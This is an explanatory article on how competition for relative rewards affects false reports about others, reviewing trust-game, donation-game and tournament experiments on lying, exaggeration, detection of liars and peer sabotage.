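# False reports about others when reporters compete for reward

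## Reporters, targets and audiences

A false report about someone else is a statement about their conduct or work that the speaker knows is untrue. Such reports matter wherever people decide whom to trust, hire, pay or promote on another person's word, as when a manager asks one employee how another performed or a journal editor asks one researcher to judge another's paper. The person supplying the information often has a stake in the decision, and is sometimes a rival of the person described or the person listening. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary theorists have studied the problem under names including gossip, peer evaluation and sabotage, and computer scientists now encounter it in groups of AI systems that report on one another. The central question is whether reporters lie more when they earn more by beating someone else.

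A report involves three parties. Suppose Ana and Ben work in the same shop, and the owner, who was away last week, asks Ana how Ben handled a large order. Ana is the reporter. Ben, whose work she describes, is the target. The owner, who receives the report and may act on it, is the audience.

Ben delivered the order on time. If Ana knows this and says that he was late, she makes a misreport, which is a report the reporter knows to be false. If she says so because she has confused his order with a colleague's, she makes an error. An honest difference of judgement involves neither a lie nor a factual mistake. For example, Ana and a colleague may both have watched Ben cut short a talk with a customer, and she found it rude while the colleague found it efficient.

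The owner may be unable to tell these cases apart, but incentives affect them differently. A larger prize gives Ana a reason to misreport but doesn't affect her memory. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, make the same distinction for formal models, where modellers usually fix the rate of error from outside, whereas lying that benefits the liar can spread through a population. Disagreement can do damage even when nobody lies. According to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, people who hold private and differing opinions of one another come to see justified behaviour as unjustified, and cooperation can eventually collapse.

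In *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca distinguish two kinds of misreport. A misrepresentation lie makes a good target look bad or a bad target look good. An exaggeration lie overstates how good or bad the target is, so an audience that believes it still judges the target in the right direction, but too strongly. If Ben had been a day late, saying he was a week late would be an exaggeration, and saying he was on time would be a misrepresentation.

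### The games behind the research

Much of the evidence comes from simple games played for money, or from mathematical models of such games.

In the trust game, an investor starts with a sum, say $10, and sends any part of it, *x*, to a receiver. The experimenter triples this amount, and the receiver decides how much, *y*, to send back. The investor ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and the receiver with 3*x* − *y* (in the classic version the receiver also starts with $10). *Aging and wisdom* explains that a purely self-interested receiver would keep everything, so a purely self-interested investor, foreseeing this, would send nothing. *The determinants of trust*, however, cites a meta-analysis of 162 trust games in which investors sent half their endowment on average. In its own large samples from six countries, investors sent 6 units out of 10, and receivers returned 34% of what they had available.

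An investor breaks even when the receiver returns a third of the tripled sum. Some receivers return more and others keep nearly everything, so knowing in advance which kind they face is worth money to investors. Someone who has already dealt with the receiver can give them this information, but the report may be false.

In the donation game, which is simpler still, a donor chooses whether to pay a cost *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*, and the recipient decides nothing. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the donor always does better in that round by refusing, but two players who each give once and receive once both end up 2 ahead. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that theorists like the game because it removes direct repayment and isolates the question of how an observer should revise a donor's reputation after seeing a single action.

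That question is the core of indirect reciprocity, the theory that people help others because a reputation for helping brings them help later. If Ana helps Ben, direct reciprocity means that Ben helps her back, while indirect reciprocity means that a third person helps her because they know she helped Ben. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes the two parts of the social norm that a community needs for this to work. An action rule specifies how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule determines whether what someone did earns them a good or bad reputation.

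In the basic models, other members of the population observe the donor's action directly. In a large community, most people see very little of what others do, so they have to rely on reports. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* states that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. When people apply the assessment rule to a false report, a helper loses help she has earned, or someone who refused to help receives it.

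The players need not be human. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents built on language models play a repeated donation game in which no pair meets more than once. Because recipients can't repay donors directly, a self-interested agent has reason to give only if its reputation affects how other agents treat it.

The tournament differs from both games because it is a way of paying people. The best-ranked participant wins a prize, as when several employees compete for one promotion. It is the clearest example of a relative reward, which depends on doing better than others. A participant can win such a reward by performing better or by making a rival perform, or appear to perform, worse. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. A false report can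 do this with very little effort, since Ana can lower the rating of Ben's work without tampering with the work itself.

### Who competes with whom

A reporter may compete with the audience, compete with the target, or share the interests of one of them. The lie that benefits the reporter differs from case to case, so the word "competition" is too coarse to describe them all.

The first case is a reporter who competes with the audience. In the trust game, this could be an investor who must describe a receiver he has just dealt with to a rival investor, and who gains when the rival chooses badly. Suppose the rival has 10 tokens and will either send them all or keep them. If the receiver returns nothing, the rival loses all 10 tokens by believing false praise and sending them. If the receiver returns half of the tripled sum, the rival would end up with 15 tokens, so false criticism that stops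 him from sending deprives him of a 5-token profit. Both lies are misrepresentations, one in the receiver's favor and the other against him. Exaggeration is of little use here because it pushes the rival towards the right choice. The false praise enriches a bad target and the false criticism impoverishes a good one, but these are side effects. Peters and Fonseca tested this arrangement in an experiment in which two teams of investors competed for a bonus.

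When the target is the reporter's rival, the profitable lie always makes the target look worse. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same promotion, and the owner will decide who gets it. If Ben did well, Ana gains by saying that he did badly. If he did badly, the truth already helps her, though she may gain more by exaggerating when ranks depend on how badly he did. Wu and colleagues found only a few relevant studies, but in those studies people who reported on rivals behaved in roughly this way, describing good conduct as bad and bad conduct accurately. A false report can also affect the owner, who has no quarrel with Ana but may promote the wrong person because of it.

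*Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) reports a field experiment with vegetable packers in India, using tournaments with the same total payout but different gaps between the prizes. The packers tended to choose tournaments with larger gaps when impartial experts evaluated the work, but sabotage rose sharply as the gaps widened when peers evaluated it.

A reporter may instead be allied with the target or the audience. A reporter who gains when the target gains, such as a parent describing a child or an agent describing a client, has reason to praise a bad target and perhaps to oversell a good one. An ally of the audience normally has reason to tell the truth, because the audience usually decides better with accurate information.

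| Reporter's stake | If the target behaved well | If the target behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| Competes with the audience | Call the target bad | Call the target good |
| Competes with the target | Call the target bad | Tell the truth, or exaggerate |
| Gains when the target gains | Tell the truth, or exaggerate | Call the target good |
| Gains when the audience gains | Tell the truth (usually) | Tell the truth |
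| No stake | No lie pays | No lie pays |

The "usually" in the fourth row covers situations in which the audience can profit by mistreating a good target. *Nasty and Noble Notes* (Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a game of this kind, in which two players decide in turn whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns €3. If only one defects, the defector earns €6 and the other earns nothing, and if both defect, neither earns anything. A reporter sees the choice of the first player, who is the target, and may send a message to the second, who is the audience and has not seen that choice. If the audience makes the same choice that the target reportedly made, then after the target cooperates, the audience earns €3 by cooperating in response to a truthful report, or €6 by defecting in response to a false one. A reporter who shares the audience's earnings would therefore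 gain €3 by slandering a target who cooperated.

Reporters can also have reasons both to lie and to be honest. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) had 160 students play rounds in which each decided how much to pay into a common pot. Between rounds, they could send messages about one another. At the end, two leaders picked their own groups for a final round, and in one version only the group that contributed more was paid for that round. A participant who had contributed generously might have wanted to damage others' reputations, but also had an interest in messages that leaders could trust, since a good record would not help if nobody believed the reports. Cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors did, and this pattern was prevalent in the competitive version. Competition between groups therefore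 does not necessarily make slander the best choice for every member.

### What a purely selfish reporter would do

An invented example puts a price on a lie. Four rivals compete for a single prize of 100. The reporter has a 25% chance of winning, and a false report about one rival would raise it to 40%. Her expected winnings go from 25 to 40, so the lie is worth 15. A selfish reporter tells it unless her dislike of lying, together with the penalty she expects, costs her more than 15. A fine of 100 with a 10% chance of detection costs 10 on average and would not stop her by itself. If she would also pay 6 to keep a clear conscience, the total comes to 16 and she stays honest. (Fining a liar presupposes some way of finding her out, and where nobody can check the truth a payment scheme can at best compare reports with one another, as peer prediction does.)

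If the same reporter receives a fixed sum of 25 whatever happens, she gains nothing by lying, and the slightest dislike of lying is enough to keep her honest. Researchers therefore compare relative rewards with fixed pay, which removes the profit from lying while keeping the opportunity the same.

How much a reporter gains from a lie also depends on whom it is about. If four competitors each have a 25% chance and a false report eliminates one, the other three rise to about 33%, a gain of about 8 percentage points each. To reach 40%, the reporter must eliminate a rival with a 37.5% chance. The other two, who started at 18.75% each, then rise to 30% without reporting anything. Eliminating a rival also benefits the remaining rivals, and the more of them there are, the smaller the liar's share of the benefit.

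The prediction is therefore that selfish reporters will lie as much as possible whenever they benefit from it. This is the benchmark for the cases that follow, and in its simple form it assumes that the audience believes the reports. An owner who knows that Ana wants Ben's promotion may discount what she says about him, and a reporter gains nothing from a lie that nobody acts on.

A laboratory experiment by Dores Cruz and colleagues allows a first comparison with the benchmark. Each of its 126 reporters played 24 rounds. In a third of the rounds they earned what the target earned, in a third what the audience earned, and in the rest a random amount that their messages could not affect. They could also stay silent, and did so about one time in three. When the target had defected and the reporter shared the target's earnings, a false report of cooperation could raise the reporter's earnings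 from €0 to €6, and 59% of the messages sent were false. When the reporter had no stake, 28% were false. Reporters lied more when they could gain from it, but many passed up a profitable lie, and others lied with nothing to gain.

Reporters who shared the audience's earnings rarely told the lie that would have helped them, which was to call a cooperative target uncooperative. Of their messages about cooperative targets, 11% were false, the same share as when the reporter had no stake. The smaller profit, €3 rather than €6, might explain a weaker effect, but it does not explain well why there was no effect. Reporters may have balked at harming someone who had just behaved well. Some may also have seen no need to lie, since an audience that cares only about money can hear the truth about a cooperative target, defect anyway and take the €6.

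## A trust-game experiment in which reporters competed with their audience

In 2020, Peters and Fonseca studied reporters who could win a bonus if their audience did badly, whereas some reporters in the experiment by Dores Cruz and colleagues earned more when their audience did well. Peters and Fonseca recruited 320 people at the University of Queensland and divided them into 20 groups of 16. Half of each group were investors and half were receivers, and they kept these roles through 20 rounds of the trust game. In every round, each investor had 10 tokens to send or keep, and nobody faced the same partner twice in a row.

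After each round, each investor wrote to the investor who would meet the same receiver next. The message stated how many tokens the investor had sent and how many the receiver had returned, and the true numbers stayed on the screen while the investor typed. The next investor read the message before deciding how much to send. Receivers knew that investors exchanged messages about them but never saw any.

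Every participant also had a colour, red or blue. In ten groups, the four red investors competed with the four blue investors for a bonus. Each investor on the team that earned more over the whole session received AUD 5, and the others received no bonus. In the other ten groups, the control condition, colour had no effect on pay and every investor received AUD 2.50. The average bonus was therefore the same in both conditions, but misleading someone could improve an investor's chances only under competition. Receivers always got AUD 2.50, so reporters were not competing with their targets, unlike workers who judge a colleague competing for the same prize.

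Participants earned about AUD 20 on average, so the AUD 5 prize was sizeable, but a single lie did little to help win it. Each team's total came from 80 turns (four investors over 20 rounds) at roughly 10 tokens each, so even a lie that cost a rival all 10 tokens reduced his team's total by only about 1%. A purely selfish reporter would still have told it, because reporters lost nothing by lying and the messages were anonymous.

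### How often investors lied

Investors sent 3,200 messages, and 26% of them misstated at least one of the two numbers. Peters and Fonseca counted all of these as lies.

| Condition | Lies to investors of the same colour | Lies to investors of the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Team bonus (AUD 5 or nothing) | 20% | 43% |
| Flat bonus (AUD 2.50) | 21% | 19% |

The bonus made a difference only when investors wrote to competitors. Investors in the bonus condition lied to teammates about as often as control investors lied to anyone. Colour alone had no visible effect, since control investors treated both colours alike.

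According to the article's abstract, lies were "twice as frequent" under competition, but the results section gives a figure of 63% more. The doubling, which is the relevant figure for a reporter addressing a rival, is roughly the difference between the rate of lying in messages to competitors (43%) and in all other messages (about 20%). Investors in the competition condition also wrote to teammates, and those more honest messages lower the condition's average to about 32%, which is 63% above the control average.

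Even so, 57% of the messages to competitors were true, whereas a selfish reporter with a trusting audience would have lied every time. Some of this honesty may have been tactical, because a rival who expects only lies can work out the truth by assuming the opposite of each message.

### Which lies they told, and whom the lies hurt

Peters and Fonseca called a receiver trustworthy if he returned at least a third of the tripled tokens, enough for the investor to break even. They classified a lie as a misrepresentation if it made a trustworthy receiver appear untrustworthy or the reverse, and as an exaggeration if it did not.

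The lies were large. In rounds in which the investor had sent something, 341 messages made the receiver look worse than he was, claiming that he had returned about 3 tokens on average when he had returned nearly 9. Another 171 made him look better, claiming nearly 15 tokens on average when he had returned about 7.

In about a quarter of rounds the investor sent nothing, and some of these investors then reported a transaction that never happened. Peters and Fonseca originally counted 150 of these invented reports as favourable to the receiver. In 40 of them, however, the receiver had supposedly returned something but less than a third, which would hardly encourage the next investor. In a *Corrigendum* (2020), they set these 40 aside as ambiguous, which left 110 favourable and 166 unfavourable reports, and reran the affected analyses. The payoff results below are the corrected ones. The comparison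 of lies to different audiences uses only rounds in which a transaction took place, so it doesn't depend on how one classifies receivers who were sent nothing.

Under competition, investors misrepresented receivers to rivals more often than to teammates, and more often than control investors did to the other colour. This held for both false praise and false criticism. When they lied to teammates, they tended to exaggerate, although the difference was statistically significant only for untrustworthy receivers. Control investors preferred lies that made the receiver look worse, whoever the audience was.

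The investors' own explanations fit this split. Those who explained a misrepresentation mentioned only harming the audience, while those who explained an exaggeration said they wanted to help the audience or to reward or punish the receiver. One investor said that if he sent 5 tokens and got 3 back, he would tell teammates he had sent 10 and got nothing, to make sure they sent nothing themselves.

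Peters and Fonseca then compared what people earned in the next round after a lie with what they earned after the truth.

| Lie | Effect on the receiver's earnings | Effect on the audience's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| False criticism of a trustworthy receiver | Lower | Lower |
| Exaggerated praise of a trustworthy receiver | No measurable difference | Lower under competition, no measurable difference in control |
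| False praise of an untrustworthy receiver | Higher | No measurable difference |
| Exaggerated criticism of an untrustworthy receiver | Lower | No measurable difference |

Surprisingly, false praise didn't measurably hurt the audience, even though investors should lose money when they believe it. This is probably because receivers changed their behaviour from round to round. They returned at least a third in 71% of the rounds in which they received anything, so someone who had kept the money once might well share it the next time. False criticism hurt rivals more reliably, because it led them to pass up profitable trades.

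Under competition, investors who received exaggerated praise earned less than those who received the truth. This result is harder to explain, because exaggerated praise should push an audience towards the right decision. The investors may have found the claims too good to believe and sent too little.

Peters and Fonseca conclude that some lies may sustain cooperation better than the truth does. The best evidence for this is that exaggerated criticism reduced the earnings of untrustworthy receivers more than accurate criticism did. In the control condition, exaggeration also strengthened the link between how a receiver had behaved and how much the next investor sent him, compared with accurate reports. But this difference was not significant under competition, and investors did not earn more from exaggerated reports than from accurate ones in either condition.

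### Why trust did not measurably fall

Under competition, investors responded less to messages from competitors than to messages from teammates. Peters and Fonseca estimated how many more tokens an investor sent after reading a claim that the receiver had returned half of what he got, rather than nothing. In the control condition the difference was 5.17 tokens. Under competition it was 3.39 tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.71 if it came from a competitor.

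Investors gave a competitor's word about half the weight of a teammate's. They also seem to have given teammates' reports less weight than control investors gave any report, although teammates lied no more often than control reporters. If that gap is more than chance, dishonest reporters also reduced investors' trust in honest ones.

Audiences don't always discount a doubtful source. LiveScience's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* describes an earlier experiment by the biologist Ralf Sommerfeld in which participants acted on a report even when other information portrayed its author as a "nasty miser". But stinginess is a weak sign of dishonesty, whereas the bonus in the Queensland experiment gave half of the investors an obvious reason to mislead the other half.

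When investors give less weight to reports, a receiver gains less from a good reputation and has more reason to keep the money. Peters and Fonseca therefore expected receivers to return less under competition, and investors to send less as a result. Receivers returned 34% on average under competition and 37% in the control condition, but neither this difference nor the difference in the amounts investors sent was statistically significant.

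This null result is weaker than it looks, mainly because receivers did not know that investors were competing and never saw the messages. The experimenters told receivers how their own bonus worked and added only that investors' bonuses might be calculated differently. To discover that reports now counted for less, a receiver would have had to notice within 20 rounds that what he returned to one investor had little to do with what the next one sent him. In the survey afterwards, receivers in both conditions were about equally concerned for their reputation and about equally convinced that investors acted on the messages. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation can survive for a while when targets are unaware that reporters have a reason to lie, but it does not show what targets do when they are aware of it.

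The data are consistent with no change, but also with a decline large enough to matter to investors. An investor who sends 10 tokens gets back 11.1 if the receiver returns 37% and 10.2 if he returns 34%, so a difference of three percentage points would eliminate most of the profit from trusting. Judging by the published test statistic, the margin of error around that difference is very roughly five points either way.

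### Lies compared with misdelivered messages

An earlier experiment by Fonseca and Peters (2018), *Will any gossip do?*, shows how receivers behave when they do know that reports are unreliable. At the University of Exeter, 288 participants played 15 rounds in groups of 12. The experimenters multiplied the money an investor sent by six for half of the receivers and by three for the rest, and investors could not tell beforehand which kind they faced. Messages therefore covered the receiver's type as well as the amounts sent and returned. Nobody competed for a bonus, so investors had no financial reason to lie or to be honest.

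Each participant took part in one of four versions, with 72 people in each:

- Investors exchanged no messages.
- Investors received accurate summaries from the computer, and their own messages went only to the experimenter.
- Investors wrote to one another, as in the later experiment.
- Investors wrote to one another, but each message had a 50% chance of being swapped for one meant for somebody else.

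About 20% of messages contained at least one false entry, and 53% of investors sent at least one such message. Investors got 11% to 12% of individual entries wrong when writing to one another, compared with 4% when writing to the experimenter. Typing errors should be equally common in both cases, so they probably explain no more than about a third of the false entries. The 2020 experiment counted every wrong number as a lie, so part of its 20% baseline was probably error too, but error can't explain the rise to 43% with competitors.

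The liars' explanations also help explain that baseline. Among investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish the receiver, and 26% said they had exaggerated good behaviour to reward him. Another 21% had made everything look good to encourage investment, and 16% had lied to get ahead of other investors even though no prize depended on it. Some gave more than one reason. The messages support the punishment motive. When a receiver had returned a tenth or less, 31% of messages made him look even worse, compared with 10% to 15% when he had returned more.

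These spontaneous lies did little visible damage. When investors wrote to one another, receivers returned about twice the share they returned without messages, and not measurably less than when investors saw accurate summaries from the computer. By the last five rounds, investors sent similar amounts whether they had one another's reports or the computer's summaries, and more than they did with neither. They relied much less on the reports than on the summaries at first, but relied on the reports more as the game went on.

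Random misdelivery did more harm. From the first five rounds onwards, receivers returned less than they did when every message reached the right person. Investors' trust fell from the sixth round and became indistinguishable from trust in the version without messages. Receivers still returned more than they did when investors couldn't communicate, which Fonseca and Peters take to mean that very inaccurate reports are better than none. The evidence that such reports raise total earnings is weaker, since the gain over having no messages fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.088).

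Misdelivery added errors to the lies that investors told anyway, so the messages in that version were far less accurate overall. The correlation between what an investor had actually sent and what the message said about it was 0.80 with ordinary messages and 0.35 with misdelivery. The comparison therefore doesn't show that lies do less harm than errors. The experimenters also told both investors and receivers about the misdelivery, but nobody warned receivers that investors might lie. Receivers' returns were lower with misdelivery within the first five rounds, before they could have learned much from experience, which suggests that the warning itself mattered. The receivers in the 2020 experiment might therefore not have gone on cooperating if they had known about the competition.

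### Money or team loyalty

The main result of the 2020 experiment is better supported than the null result, because whole groups either had the team bonus or did not, and only messages to competitors changed. But the bonus both gave investors a financial reason to mislead the other colour and turned two arbitrary colours into teams.

After the game, investors rated their bond with other investors on a scale from 1 to 7. In the control condition they gave their own colour 3.60 and the other colour 3.28. Under competition the ratings were 5.29 and 2.94. An investor who misled a rival may have wanted the AUD 5, felt loyal to his team, or disliked the other side. The ratings can't separate these motives, partly because investors gave them after 20 rounds of play, when the competition and the lies that came with it could have caused some of the feeling.

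Dislike of the other side explains the pattern somewhat better than affection for one's own. If loyalty had made investors more honest, they would have lied to teammates less than control investors lied to their own colour, but the rates were 20% and 21%. An online follow-up also supports this explanation. Peters and Fonseca asked 81 British adults to imagine playing the game and rate, again from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to help or harm the next investor. Ratings were 0.67 points higher for a teammate than for a neutral investor, and 2.16 points lower for a rival. These imagined rivals also competed in teams, so the follow-up doesn't separate the effect of money from that of group identity either.

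In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters (2021) had 160 students at Exeter compete as individuals, without teams or colours. Each student was an investor in a network of eight, and the four who earned the most over 24 rounds each received a £2 bonus. Lies made up 36% of their messages, compared with about 20% in the 2018 experiment, which took place in the same laboratory but had no bonus for beating others. The increase suggests that a relative reward can raise lying even without team loyalty. But the experiments were three years apart and differed in more than the bonus. For instance, investors in the later one were asked in nearly every round how accurate they thought the latest message was, which may have made them think of lying. A direct test would give some groups the individual prize and others a flat payment, with everything else unchanged.

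### Whether audiences detect liars and make them pay

The two studies in the 2021 paper test whether audiences catch liars and treat them worse afterwards, which would make lying less attractive.

In an online study, 82 British adults made hypothetical decisions about 12 receivers. In each round, they first read a report that was true, too favourable or too harsh. They then chose how much to send to the receiver, learned how much he returned, and said how many of 10 tokens they would entrust to the reporter if he were the receiver. Fonseca and Peters had fixed each receiver's behaviour in advance, so when a report was false, participants got back more or less than they expected.

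Participants trusted liars less when the lie had misled them. A reporter who had falsely criticised a good receiver got 2.15 tokens less than one who had described him truthfully, and false praise of a bad receiver cost the reporter 1.54 tokens. Exaggerated criticism of a bad receiver cost 0.60 tokens, though it had slightly increased the participants' earnings. Exaggerated praise of a good receiver brought no significant penalty. Among truthful reporters, those who had described a good receiver got about one token more than those who had warned about a bad one.

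The participants in this study had an easy task in one respect, because the instructions told them that some reporters always lied. No real money depended on their choices. In the laboratory study with 160 students, investors lied of their own accord, with earnings at stake. The receivers were strategies that 24 other people had written down beforehand, which kept each receiver's behaviour stable.

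Investors rated each message from 0 (certainly inaccurate) to 100 (certainly accurate), once on reading it and again after dealing with the receiver. On first reading, they rated false criticism of good receivers, the most damaging kind of slander, as more accurate than the truth about them.

Investors were better at telling true reports from false ones once they had experience with the receiver. They then rated true reports about bad receivers 34 points higher than false praise of them, and true reports about good receivers about 22 points higher than false criticism. False praise is easier to catch because an investor who believes it sends money and finds out whether it comes back. An investor who believes false criticism may send nothing and never learn that the report was wrong. A reporter who wants to mislead a rival without being caught therefore does better with false criticism, which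 was also the lie that cost rivals money in the 2020 experiment.

The paper's subtitle overstates the evidence by calling people "adept" at detecting lies. If a rating above 50 counts as "honest" and one below 50 as "dishonest", investors were right 62% of the time after meeting the receiver. Fonseca and Peters compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but about 64% of the messages were honest, so an investor who believed every message would have scored slightly better. The ratings themselves are more convincing, since they show that investors could tell some lies from the truth, even if the ratings often fell on the wrong side of 50.

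At the end of this study, each investor decided how many of 10 tokens to entrust to the person who had sent the latest message. The experimenters tripled the amount, so low trust cost the reporter money. The average amounts entrusted were as follows, with the number of liars in brackets.

| Latest report | About a trustworthy receiver | About an untrustworthy receiver |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5.85 tokens | 2.80 tokens |
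| Too favourable | 4.00 tokens (3 liars) | 4.36 tokens (22 liars) |
| Too harsh | 3.46 tokens (28 liars) | 5.00 tokens (5 liars) |

Reporters who had slandered a good receiver got 2.39 fewer tokens than those who had told the truth. When the receiver was bad, reporters who had given false praise got more than those who had given an honest warning (4.36 tokens versus 2.80), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

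Investors who were certain that a report was accurate sent the reporter about 2 tokens more than those who were certain that it was inaccurate. But investors also favoured reporters who brought good news. Regardless of how accurate they thought the report was, they sent nearly 3 tokens more to a reporter who said that the receiver had returned half of his tokens than to one who said that he had returned nothing. People may think better of those who speak well of others, or they may credit the reporter with the profit they made from a good receiver.

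If reporters anticipated this, they would have a reason to stop slandering good receivers, but also to keep quiet about bad ones or praise them. The study cannot show whether they would act on these reasons, because investors learned of this last decision only after writing all their messages. It also relies on one decision per investor and includes only a handful of some kinds of liars.

In everyday life a reporter can also make punishment harder by presenting a lie as hearsay. Giardini and colleagues describe a study, based on written scenarios, in which people were more likely to attribute information to somebody else when it was false, especially when the characters were competing for a scarce resource.

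### Several reports against one lie

In all these experiments, the audience heard at most one report about each receiver. A manager who asks three colleagues about Ben, rather than only Ana, can compare their answers. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, tested whether comparing several reports limits the damage from one false report.

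The participants were 132 biology students in Kiel and Vienna, who played in groups of 12. In most rounds a student could pay €1.25 to give another student €2.00, a version of the donation game. Students also wrote short comments about others' past decisions. Later, each student decided whether to help the same person under three conditions: seeing that person's full record, one comment about it, or three comments by different authors.

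Three comments guided donors better than one. When the researchers grouped donors by how often the target had helped others, the target's record explained 98% of the variation in the groups' average willingness to help after three comments and 61% after one. Oddly, it explained only 46% when donors saw the record itself. These percentages are based on six group averages, so they greatly overstate how predictable individual donors were.

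In other rounds, the researchers supplied ready-made comments in fixed proportions, which imitates a false report among true ones. When donors saw one positive and one negative comment, 47% helped, compared with 71% when they saw two positive and one negative, and 32% when they saw one positive and two negative. Donors followed the majority, so a single dissenting comment could not reverse a target's reputation.

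A single negative comment among positive ones may still do some harm. Donors who read three positive comments helped 81% of the time, ten percentage points more than those who read two positive comments and one negative, though this difference was not significant. A single positive comment did not measurably help a bad target. Donors who read three negative comments helped about half the time, more often than those who read two negative comments and one positive. Few donors saw three negative comments, so that figure is unreliable, but Sommerfeld and colleagues suspect people are reluctant to believe anyone is entirely bad.

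The students who wrote comments had nothing to gain by lying, as Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* makes the same criticism of most gossip experiments. When reporters have no motive to deceive, false reports are likely to be a minority, and the accurate majority will correct them, but this correction can fail when reporters compete.

The lie rates from the 2020 experiment can be used to estimate how often a majority of reports would mislead an investor. Suppose an investor hears three reports about a receiver and follows the majority. If each report has a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way, the majority misleads the investor about 10% of the time. If each has a 43% chance, the majority misleads the investor about 40% of the time, which is barely better than relying on a single report. These figures are upper limits if reporters lie independently,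 because some of the lies were exaggerations that pointed in the right direction. But four rivals who all gain from the same investor's mistakes have the same reason to slander the same good receiver, and if they do, their agreement will make the lie more convincing.

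## Workers who count each other's output for a bonus

Colleagues who rate one another for a single bonus compete with the people they rate, so each gains by making the others' good work look worse. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, recreated this situation with 160 students in 20 sessions of eight. For 30 minutes, the students completed form letters, addressed envelopes by hand and stuffed them. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. The office work was real, since the letters were for candidates for a job in the economics department.

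Everyone then walked around the room, counted the envelopes in each of the other seven boxes, opened one random envelope from each and graded its quality from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. Students identified themselves only by a participant number, so nobody could link a rating to a name. For an independent benchmark, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count all the envelopes and judge how deliverable they were.

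The figures below come from the 2007 working paper. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm published an article under the same title in 2010, and its abstract has the same conclusions but no numbers.

### Four ways to pay for an envelope

A student's score was the number of envelopes, *N*, multiplied by the quality grade, *Q*. In half of the sessions, students earned a dollar per point and nothing more, which economists call a piece rate. In the other half, the student with the highest score also won $25:

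- Highest scorer: pay = *N* × *Q* + 25
- Everyone else: pay = *N* × *Q*

The experimenters also varied whose ratings counted, which made four versions with five sessions each.

| Ratings that determined pay | No bonus | $25 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter's | Piece rate | Tournament |
| The average of the experimenter's and seven peers' | Peer-rated piece rate | Peer-rated tournament |

Students counted and graded each other's work in all four versions, even when their ratings had no effect on pay.

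In the peer-rated tournament, a selfish student would report zero for everyone else. Suppose a rival has finished 12 envelopes that deserve a grade of 0.8, for a score of 9.6. If one student reports zero for both the count and the grade, and the other seven evaluators are honest, the average count falls to 10.5, the average grade to 0.7 and the score to 7.35. This calculation follows the instructions students received. The paper's formula averages the eight scores instead, which would leave the rival with 8.4. Under the instructions, a student who did this to all seven rivals would gain a lead of 2.25 points over any who were equally productive. At the pace students worked in this tournament, earning those points honestly would have taken about seven minutes.

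If all eight students reported zero for each other, the lies would cancel out and only the experimenter's ratings would separate the contestants. A student who deserved $9.60 before the bonus would receive 15 cents. Each student would still do best by reporting zero, whatever the others did.

### What the students reported

The table shows averages per student. The last two columns give the number of envelopes multiplied by the quality grade, first according to the postal worker and then according to peers. The table combines the two piece-rate versions because the researchers found no significant differences between them.

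| Version | Envelopes finished | Postal worker's score | Peers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate (both versions) | 13.65 | 11.12 | 11.74 |
| Tournament | 14.78 | 12.29 | 11.34 |
| Peer-rated tournament | 12.30 | 9.63 | 7.60 |

Without a bonus, peers were slightly more generous than the postal worker, though the difference may be due to chance. In the peer-rated tournament, they credited each rival with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did, a reduction of 21%. The gap was nearly one envelope in the ordinary tournament, where peers' ratings could not affect anyone's pay, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.09).

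Some of these gaps may reflect honest disagreement. The postal worker judged only whether an envelope could be delivered, while students also checked the letter inside for mistakes. If the bonus made people rush their letters, an honest peer would have found more to criticise than the postal worker did. But false counts also became more common, and disagreement over quality can't explain those. Almost 80% of counts were correct under the piece rate, fewer than 60% in the tournament, and fewer than 50% in the peer-rated tournament. The wrong counts under the piece rate were mostly off by one or two envelopes and were probably errors, since nobody had anything to gain.

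### Emotion or strategy

Students who underrated rivals in the ordinary tournament had no financial reason to do so. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition itself produced an emotional, perhaps unconscious, reaction. Peers under-reported output by 0.95 envelopes in that tournament, where their ratings didn't affect pay, and by 2.03 in the peer-rated tournament, where they did. The researchers therefore attribute 47% of the larger figure to emotion and 53% to strategy.

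This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which requires that students felt the same hostility in both tournaments and that it had the same effect on their ratings. But a student who is only irritated by a rival might hold back after learning that a low rating will cost the rival money. Another might become more hostile because she expects the rival to underrate her.

The share attributed to emotion also depends on the baseline. Under the piece rate, peers' ratings were 0.61 envelopes higher than the postal worker's. Measured from that level, ratings fell by 1.57 envelopes in the ordinary tournament and by 2.64 in the peer-rated one, so emotion accounts for 59% of the larger fall. As a share of rivals' output, the reductions are 8% and 21%, and emotion accounts for 37%. The data therefore don't support a figure as precise as 47%.

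The pattern of grades fits the idea of two motives. In the ordinary tournament, students underrated rivals who had produced as much as they had, but did not underrate those further ahead by much more. In the peer-rated tournament, grades kept falling as a rival's lead grew, as one would expect from students trying to win. Confusion could also explain the grades in the ordinary tournament. Its instructions referred to an "average count" by the experimenter, so some students may have thought that several people's counts mattered.

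### Why students did not report zero

Very few students followed the selfish strategy of giving rivals zero. Of roughly 280 reports in the peer-rated tournament, nine gave a rival zero envelopes, and 22 gave fewer than five. The average student credited rivals with about a fifth less than they had earned, although giving them zero carried no penalty and would have improved the student's own chance of winning $25.

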